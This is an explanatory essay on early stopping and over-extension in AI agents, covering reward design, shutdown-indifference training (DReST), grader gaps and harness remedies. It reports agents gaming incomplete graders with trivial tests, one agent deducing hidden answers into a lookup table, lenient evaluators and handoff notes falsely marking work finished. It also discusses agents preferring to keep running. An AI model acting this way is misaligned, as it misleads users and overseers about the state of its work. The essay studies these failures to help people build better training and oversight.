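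The method works less cleanly on mathematics, where the agent must decide when to stop reasoning. Changing a single reasoning step rarely alters the chance of success, so Liu and colleagues used earlier points in the same chain of reasoning as the "continue" examples. These are shorter than the "terminate" examples, so the model could again use length as a cue. The trained model still solved more competition problems than the untrained one and used fewer tokens.

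When Liu and colleagues added reinforcement learning, conversations tended to become longer. The reward may explain this. The agent received +1 for stopping once the success rate had reached 50% and +1 for continuing at any lower rate, with no penalty for asking questions. If the success rate never reached 50%, the agent would receive the full reward for asking questions indefinitely.

### Why indifference to length is a different goal

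*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) proposes another reward that targets run length, in order to prevent advanced agents from resisting shutdown. An agent that prefers longer runs might act to keep itself running. The reward is meant to train agents to have no preference between runs of different lengths, while still preferring better results among runs of the same length.

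Their reward function is called DReST, short for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. The agent goes through the same environment several times in a series, and a length becomes less rewarding each time the agent chooses it. For collecting a coin of value v, the reward is

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × v/m.

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, N is the number of earlier runs in the series that had this length, i is the position of the current run, and k is the number of available lengths. The final term divides by m, the most the agent could collect in a run of the chosen length, so the agent gets no extra reward for a long run just because more coins are available.

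Suppose there are two lengths, λ is 0.9, and the agent has chosen the long run three times. For the fourth run, the multiplier is 0.9^1.5, or 0.85, for another long run, and 0.9^(−1.5), or 1.17, for a short one. The agent would score higher by alternating, but it can't tell which run of the series it is in, so its best policy is to choose each length half the time and collect as much as possible either way.

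In one test environment, a run ends after four steps unless the agent presses a button that adds four more. The agent can reach a coin worth 2 in the short run and a coin worth 3 in the long one. The ideal DReST agent presses the button with 50% probability, then takes the best coin it has time for. Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy that maximises the DReST reward does this. In experiments, simple agents in nine small grid worlds learned to do so, and they learned to collect coins only slightly more slowly than conventionally trained agents.

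This is the wrong behavior for an agent that has to decide when its work is done. If the extra coin value is worth four more steps, an agent with good stopping judgment should press the button every time. A DReST agent doesn't press it half the time, and Thornley and colleagues define usefulness so that this does not count against the agent. Applying the reward directly to the number of turns before submission would train a software agent to submit unfinished repairs at random.

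Thornley and colleagues do not intend deployed agents to stop at random. They argue that, under further assumptions about advanced agents, this kind of training would produce agents that never give anything up to make their own shutdown earlier or later. The argument is theoretical, and the grid-world experiments don't test it. In their framework, a run ends when someone shuts the agent down, which is separate from finishing a task. The agent can still prefer to finish a task sooner, as long as it does not care how long it keeps running afterwards.

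The two goals could conflict if developers try to prevent early stopping by rewarding length itself. That might give an agent a preference for staying in operation, which DReST is meant to avoid. Rewarding completed work and letting the agent finish a task without shutting down would carry less of this risk.

### Graders that check only part of the task

A length penalty discourages further work by subtracting from the reward, and an incomplete grader can also discourage it by giving no reward for it. Suppose a task has ten requirements and the grader always checks the same four. An agent that learns which four matter can stop after meeting them and still get the full reward. If there is even a small penalty per turn, it gets more reward by stopping there than by continuing. This would explain why the agents Greenblatt observed mostly skipped parts that were hard to check.

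In *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, Fu describes this behavior from experience training and evaluating coding agents. The agent guesses in its reasoning which tests the grader will run. It then writes a few easy tests, passes them and declares the task finished without testing unusual cases. Monitors that look for cheating find nothing, because the agent does not tamper with the grader or insert the expected answers. In an example Fu gives from research at Google DeepMind, an agent tests only that a function returns an empty list when given one, then writes a function that always returns an empty list.

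Fu reports that better fine-tuning examples, or a crude loop that forces the agent to continue, often help. Fu also reports that the problem tends to get worse as models become more capable. These are a practitioner's observations, without counts or a controlled comparison.

Fu's explanation is that models form a picture of the grader and work to satisfy it. One finding Fu cites fits this poorly. When OpenAI trained a model with reinforcement learning and no safety training, the share of outputs that mentioned a possible evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests but stayed at zero on capability tests, which are more like coding tasks. The model may have recognised the capability tests as evaluations without saying so. But incomplete grading can cause early stops even if the agent never thinks about a grader, because training reinforces whatever earned the reward.

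A developer can reduce the incentive to skip requirements without checking more of them per run. If the grader picks four of the ten at random for each run, an agent that skips one requirement has a 40% chance of failing. Saving three turns at a penalty of 0.01 per turn would not be worth that risk. The developer still needs a reliable check for every requirement, which is hardest to provide for the parts that agents skip most.

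A grader can also test for more than the task describes. According to the essay *Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, OpenAI audited some of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, and found that 18.8% of them had tests for behavior that the description did not mention. On such a task, an agent that does everything requested and stops may get no reward. If the agent keeps working and finds the hidden requirement, training will reward the extra work, whether or not a user would have wanted it.

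### Environments with no user to return to

The same essay argues that training may teach some agents never to stop. An agent that has run out of legitimate ideas for a programming task could tell a real user that it is stuck. Many training environments may have no user, and their graders reward only a solution, so the agent learns to keep trying, including by illegitimate means if the grader has a weakness.

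Adding a few impossible tasks to training may not be enough. Developers can easily create a task about a file that does not exist and reward the agent for saying so, but the agent discovers this kind of problem within a few turns. If no training task takes millions of tokens to recognise as impossible, the agent could learn to admit defeat early in a run but never late in one. That would be a length prior towards over-extension, because the chance of a justified stop would fall as the run went on.

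The essay adds that different companies build these environments and probably disagree about when an agent should ask for help, refuse or report failure. An agent that finds no consistent rule may default to continuing the task. The author calls all of this speculation and acknowledges having no direct evidence that the simulated users are inconsistent.

In group training, the pressure against admitting failure comes from hard tasks that a few attempts solve. If a task is impossible and all eight attempts score 0, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from them. If one of the eight succeeds, a run that reports being stuck has an advantage of −0.125, because it scores 0 and the group average is 0.125. A run that wanders until the limit gets no penalty if the developer excludes cut-off runs from the loss. This exclusion protects long, productive runs, but it also makes admitting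 failure worse for the agent than working until it is cut off.

A reward for reporting failure would not solve this by itself. Suppose that a simulated user gives 0.2 for an honest report. If turns are free, the agent loses nothing by continuing until just before the limit and reporting then. With a price of 0.01 per turn, waiting has a cost. Success would raise the reward from 0.2 to 1, so by the one-step rule the agent should report once its chance of succeeding on the next turn falls below

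0.01 / (1 − 0.2) = 1.25%.

The agent would give up on tasks it could solve if the reward for reporting or the penalty for length were too large.

A developer could test the essay's main prediction with impossible tasks. Each would contain the same decisive evidence that no solution exists, but the agent would find it at turn 3 in some versions and at turn 300 in others. If the agent usually reported the problem in the early versions but kept working in the late ones, the developer could add impossible tasks with late evidence to the training set and see whether the difference disappeared.

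## Correcting early and late stops in deployment

A company that builds on another developer's model can't change how the model was trained, but it can change the prompt, the tools and the harness, which can greatly affect when an agent stops. The best-known case involves Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025.

### Hurrying with room to spare

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, found that Sonnet 4.5 tracked its context window. As the window filled, the model summarised its work and made decisions faster to finish. Nolan (2025) reports in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Cognition also saw it cut corners or leave tasks unfinished when it estimated that little space was left, even if plenty remained. Its estimates of the remaining tokens were very precise but consistently too low.

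Cognition fixed this by switching on a version with a million-token window while still capping use at 200,000 tokens. The model's ordinary window is 200,000 tokens, according to Anthropic's documentation, so the agent had no more usable room than before. It only estimated that it had more, and the shortcuts stopped, though Nolan gives no counts. Even with this problem, Sonnet 4.5 raised Devin's scores on complete tasks by 12% and let it run for longer, according to *Announcing Devin Agent Preview with Sonnet 4.5* (Marcu, 2025).

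Anthropic saw the same behavior in a harness for building whole applications. When the context window filled up, the harness could make room by compaction, which lets the same agent continue, or by a context reset, which clears the window and starts a new agent. The new agent reads a handoff document describing the state of the work and the next steps. Anthropic found that compaction alone was not enough for Sonnet 4.5, because the agent didn't start with an empty window and could still hurry. Resets solved the problem but made the harness slower and more complicated, and used more tokens. The new agent also depends on the handoff document for anything it can't find in the files.

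Anthropic then ran the same harness with Opus 4.5. *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that the early wrap-up "was gone" and that the resets had become "dead weight". In its other account, the company makes the slightly weaker claim that the new model "largely removed" the behavior. Anthropic dropped the resets and ran each build as one continuous session with compaction. For Opus 4.6, it also stopped dividing the work into separate stages.

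Neither account gives a rate of early stopping for these models. Both also seem to conflict with Greenblatt's impression that Opus 4.5 often finished just before it filled its context window. Greenblatt was using different software on unusually hard tasks, so the behavior may have persisted there after disappearing from Anthropic's application builds.

### A learned habit or a wrong estimate?

If a full window ends the run, an agent that is short of space should finish what it can. Suppose a job needs another 60,000 tokens and the window has room for 80,000, but the agent thinks it has room for only 30,000. Wrapping up is reasonable given that estimate, but the agent actually has room to finish the job. By the definition used here, an agent that only misjudges its remaining space does not have a length prior.

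Cognition's fix supports this interpretation and is evidence against a fixed stopping length, provided that the two versions of the model differed only in their windows. An agent that habitually stopped after 150,000 tokens should have kept doing so when the nominal window grew, because its actual history was just as long.

Training may explain the low estimates. Training without compaction, one of the causes Greenblatt lists, could have taught the model to guess low. If so, the length of its training runs would affect when it stops by changing its estimates. That would fit the finding that the model kept hurrying even with compaction, although it may not have known that the harness would make more room.

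In *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible* (timkellogg.me, 2025), an outside commentator guesses that Anthropic trained the model to work inside Claude Code, which would have taught it to summarise near the limit. That would explain the summaries better than it would explain the unfinished tasks. Both explanations are guesses about training that Anthropic has not described.

An operator can partly test why an agent hurries without retraining it. The test would separately vary the context window size that the model perceives and whether the prompt explains that the harness will summarise the history and let the agent continue. If the explanation alone stopped the hurrying, the agent had been acting reasonably on a wrong assumption about the harness. If the agent still hurried despite a clear explanation and a correct estimate of the window size, a trained habit would be more likely.

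### Instructions, and a better way to wait

The easiest remedy is to tell the agent to keep going, which can help if it has misunderstood what the user values. In the experiment with type errors, agents began a repair in far more runs when the prompt gave credit for each error fixed. But an instruction to be thorough doesn't specify what the agent has missed, and Greenblatt's agents stopped early despite strong instructions of this kind.

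*EdgeBench* tests a more elaborate instruction called goal mode. The harness prompts the agent to write down a goal at the start, keep it active throughout, and mark it complete only after validating the work. On 14 tasks with a 12-hour limit, goal mode raised GPT-5.4's average score from 26.1 to 31.8, but raised GPT-5.5's only from 42.6 to 43.1. Two tasks account for about four fifths of GPT-5.4's gain, and each average uses at most three runs per task. The harness blocked early stops with or without goal mode, so the comparison doesn't show the instruction's effect by itself.

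Sometimes an agent seems to stop early because the request was vague. In Anthropic's harness, a planning agent expands a prompt of one to four sentences into a full specification. It turned a request for a retro game maker into a list of 16 features. Without the planner, the coding agent attempted less and produced an application with fewer features. Such an agent may have finished everything it set out to do. If so, telling it what the finished product should contain is more useful than telling it to keep working.

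Another easy change is to give the agent fewer chances to quit. *SentinelBench* (2026) tests agents on monitoring tasks, where they must wait for something to happen and then respond. On tasks lasting up to 40 minutes, GPT-5.4 succeeded 56% of the time when it waited with an ordinary sleep command and 69% of the time with a dedicated waiting tool. Most of the failures with the sleep command happened because the agent gave up too early.

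The method of waiting could matter because it changes how many times an agent decides whether to continue. An agent that wakes every minute for 40 minutes makes 40 such decisions. If it had a 1% chance of stopping at each one, 33% of runs would end early. If it woke every ten minutes, it would make four decisions and only 4% of runs would end early. The published comparison doesn't show that this is how the tool helped, but an operator could check by counting the decisions in each run.

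### Showing the budget that remains

A budget display corrects an agent's wrong estimate of the time, tokens or tool calls it has left. Raising the limit does little if the agent doesn't plan around it. In *Budget-Aware Tool-Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025), Liu and colleagues reported that a plain web-search agent stopped benefiting from a larger allowance at about 100 tool calls. They addressed this by keeping the agent informed of how much it had used and how much remained.

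An agent that sees only how much of its context window it has used may start to wrap up too early. Suppose a run may use 2 million tokens in total, and the harness compacts the context whenever a 200,000-token window is nearly full. After 180,000 tokens, the agent has used 90% of its window but only 9% of its total budget. The harness should show both figures and explain what happens when the window fills.

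With Cognition's fix, a model that expects a million tokens but gets 200,000 no longer hurries, but it also has no cue to save its notes before the real limit. The harness has to compact the history or prompt the agent to save its state before it is cut off.

Agents can also treat a budget as a target, as small models did when Zhang and colleagues told them how many actions they could take. Showing an agent its budget can therefore make one that used to stop too early work for too long instead, unless the prompt makes clear that it can leave some of the budget unused.

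### Refusing the stop

A stop hook is a rule in the harness that intercepts an agent's attempt to finish and prompts it to keep working. It prevents early stops, including accidental ones caused by a missing tool call. Kang and colleagues compared runs with and without a stop hook on security tasks and found clear gains from using one. Two benchmarks of longer tasks use stop hooks as standard.

The harness in EdgeBench refuses voluntary stops and automatically resumes runs after crashes, full context windows and network failures. Using the average scores on the 51 tasks that ByteDance released publicly, Zheng and colleagues calculated that each of five models made 31–43% of its gain between hours 2 and 12 after hour 6. The scores for all 134 tasks give a slightly lower range:

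| Model | Score at 2 hours | At 6 hours | At 12 hours | Share of the gain after hour 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 48.1 | 51.3 | 26% |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 44.5 | 48.4 | 34% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 36.5 | 39.3 | 29% |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 32.9 | 37.4 | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23.3 | 29.0 | 31.0 | 26% |

The last six hours are 60% of that period, so progress slowed but didn't end. This shows that there was still useful work to do, but measuring how much of it was done because of the hook would require matching runs in which the agents were free to stop.

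*Infrathon* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gave six models 25 tasks in speeding up and improving the software that trains and runs AI systems. The time limits were 12 or 24 hours, and a hook prompted any agent that tried to finish early to continue. The paper describes three runs in which the agent declared the work complete and then improved it. GLM 5.3 Flash raised its score on one task by 24.8%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by 14.0% and GPT-6 Astra by 7.3%. DeepSeek did so by loading data during training.

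Hu and colleagues selected these three runs, so the percentages don't estimate a hook's average benefit. The full set of 150 runs is a better guide to the effect of extra time. In 135 of them, the best score improved during the second half of the time limit. But among runs that already had a positive score at the halfway point, the median gain was 3.05%, while 33 runs gained more than 10%. One of the 24-hour tasks reserves eight GPUs, so the second half of each run uses 96 GPU-hours. Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on the value of a small improvement and the chance of a large one.

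Hooks waste money when the work is finished. They also give an agent more opportunities to exploit a flawed grader. During EdgeBench's development, an agent simulating the flow around a cylinder received the size of its error on each test case. Over more than 400 submissions, it used those errors to work out the hidden answers and put them in a lookup table. It scored a perfect 1.000, while the best solution based on physics scored 0.165. ByteDance revised or removed the affected tasks. An operator who won't let an agent stop until its score is high enough creates the same incentive to exploit the grader.

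A hook therefore needs a spending limit and a way for the agent to report that it is stuck. The check-again prompt that Shen and colleagues used is gentler because the agent can confirm its answer and stop. An operator could also refuse only stops that fail an independent test, but then the main concern is the quality of that test.

### Checking completion from outside

Agents tend to overrate their own work, so Anthropic uses a separate evaluator. Before each stage of a build, the evaluator and the coding agent agree on the criteria for finishing it. One stage of the game maker had 27 criteria. The evaluator later clicks through the running application as a user would and grades it against them. If any grade falls below its threshold, the stage fails and the coding agent receives a list of faults.

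Anthropic compared this harness with a single Opus 4.5 agent on the game-maker request. The single agent built an application in which the game characters didn't respond to the controls. The full harness produced a playable game but cost more than 20 times as much. This was only one comparison, and the harness also included the planner, so the improvement can't be attributed to the evaluator alone.

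In early runs, the evaluator found real faults, judged them minor and approved the work anyway. It also tested superficially. Anthropic had to read the evaluator's logs and revise its instructions several times before its judgments were acceptable, and some bugs still got through.

Repeated checking makes leniency more costly. Suppose that an evaluator wrongly passes unfinished work 10% of the time and that its errors are independent. If the agent submits unfinished work five times, the chance that at least one submission passes is

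1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%.

An agent that keeps trying to stop will often get an unfinished product approved, even though each check is fairly reliable. Requiring the agent to respond to the faults listed in the previous check would help, because the evaluator could then recheck each fault instead of forming a new overall impression.

Passing automated tests doesn't always mean the work is complete. In Infrathon, a separate model reviews each submission for violations of the task instructions before the hidden tests run. On one task, solutions from two agents passed the public tests comfortably but rounded numbers at the wrong point in the calculation, which changed the required method. The reviewer rejected both, and the agents corrected their solutions or returned to earlier versions. A harness that relied only on the public tests would have accepted both solutions.

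An evaluator's value also depends on the model it checks. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced the check after every stage with a single check at the end. It found the evaluator useful for tasks at the edge of the model's ability but an unnecessary expense for tasks the model could reliably handle alone.

### A fresh context without losing the work

Context resets are the most elaborate of these remedies. EdgeBench tests a version called the Ralph loop, in which the harness repeatedly starts a new agent on the same files and lets each one work for up to two hours. Each agent reads and updates a progress file, and the harness adds the grader's feedback before the next agent starts. On the same 14 tasks as goal mode, the loop raised GPT-5.5's average from 42.6 to 43.4 and GPT-5.4's from 26.1 to 27.6.

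These averages are small, but results varied widely between tasks. GPT-5.5 gained 24 points on a task about tracing groundwater contamination and lost 21 on one about designing a web server. Sonnet 4.5 was not in the test, so the results don't measure how much a reset helps an agent that hurries near its limit. They do suggest that operators should not expect resets to help every model.

A reset can fail because the handoff is incomplete or wrongly describes the project as finished, as some of the notes Greenblatt saw did. Notes and files also seem to be imperfect replacements for the full history. EdgeBench compares Claude Opus 4.8 with context windows of 200,000 and one million tokens on 42 tasks. With the larger window, the model scored 5.8 points higher after two hours and 4.4 points higher after twelve, although it could save anything to files in both setups.

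Discarding the files as well is usually a mistake while the agent is still making progress. On 17 EdgeBench tasks, Opus 4.8 averaged 43.0 points in continuous 12-hour runs. The best of six separate two-hour attempts, each starting from nothing, averaged 36.1. Hu and colleagues made a similar comparison with two models on six tasks, and the single long run won 9 times out of 12. Several short attempts remained competitive on the smallest components but did much worse on complete systems. (Restarting after an agent has quit is a different case, because no working run is lost.)

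### Ending runs that are going to fail

For over-extension, the operator needs a rule that ends a run sooner. Ruan, Huang and colleagues developed one in *Doomed from the Start* (2026), using three small open models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. The models played a crafting game called TextCraft, for up to 20 rounds, and shopped on a simulated website called WebShop, for up to 10. The rule works as follows:

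1. After each of the first six rounds, a linear probe reads the model's activations at the end of its latest action and estimates how likely the run is to fail.
2. If the estimate exceeds a threshold for that round, the harness ends the run.
3. The thresholds come from earlier runs with known outcomes. The software searches for the combination that saves the most tokens while keeping a chosen share of the successful runs alive through all six checks.

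The thresholds have to be set together because each check can stop runs that would have succeeded, and these losses add up. If two checks each let 98% of successful runs continue, between 96% and 98% pass both, depending on how much the runs they wrongly stop overlap. The table shows the share of all generated tokens that the rule saved when the target was to keep 90% or 95% of successful runs.

| Task and model | Tokens saved, keeping 90% | Tokens saved, keeping 95% |
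|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, Qwen-2.5-7B | 60.2% | 45.0% |
| TextCraft, Qwen3-1.7B | 47.3% | 26.8% |
| TextCraft, Llama-3.2-3B | 34.7% | 17.2% |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 54.9% | 41.5% |
| WebShop, Qwen-2.5-7B | 35.9% | 20.6% |
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-3B | 24.7% | 13.6% |

Losing a tenth of the successes can be worthwhile if it saves enough tokens. Suppose that 100 runs use a million tokens and 40 succeed, at 25,000 tokens per success. With the best result in the table, the operator would get 36 successes for about 398,000 tokens, or roughly 11,000 each. The operator could use the saved tokens for new attempts, but these won't necessarily recover the four lost successes, which may have been on harder tasks.

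A formal guarantee requires more data. To be 95% confident that a rule keeps at least 99% of successes, an operator would need to test it on 299 successful runs and lose none, because 0.99^299 is just under 5%. For a threshold of at least 97.4%, the operator would need about 114 successful runs.

The method also needs access to the model's activations, which most companies that use a model through an online service don't have. Ruan and colleagues tested a version that used only visible signs, such as error messages and output length. It was barely better than chance after the first round and became informative only around the third or fourth, when more than a third of the runs had finished. Asking the model whether success is still possible, as Lin and colleagues did, doesn't require this access.

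These rules suit tasks with a clear success or failure. On open-ended tasks, a run that looks hopeless may still improve. In 51 of the 150 Infrathon runs, the agent set a new best score after going at least a quarter of its time without improving, and in 29 of these the new score was more than 1% higher. On a video-compression task, Qwen 3.8 Flash was stuck at 6.05 for nearly seven hours before it reached 8.58. A rule that ended stalled runs would have prevented those gains, which is why Zheng and colleagues based their controller on headroom.

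### What a harness can hide

None of these remedies changes the model's weights, so a length prior can remain while its effects disappear from the usual measurements. Suppose a model has a stop hazard of 5% at every turn and the harness refuses every stop for 200 turns. Each run lasts 200 turns and contains about ten attempts to stop. A model with half the hazard would make about five attempts, but its runs would be just as long. The operator could see the difference only by logging the refused stops.

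A model's tendency to stop early can return when it runs in a harness that accepts stops. An agent that can't end its run may instead repeat old checks, make trivial edits or wait for time to run out. A higher final score doesn't rule this out, since a few productive turns can raise the best score even if most are wasted.

Harness rules can also outlast the problem they were meant to solve, as Anthropic's resets did. When the company first tried to simplify its harness, it removed many parts at once, lost performance and couldn't tell which parts had mattered. It then removed one at a time. An operator can test the hook the same way with each new model by letting a small random sample of runs end when the agent chooses and checking how many are unfinished. If few are, the hook may no longer be worth keeping. If many are, the model still stops early, although the sample won't show whether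 the length of its training episodes is the reason.
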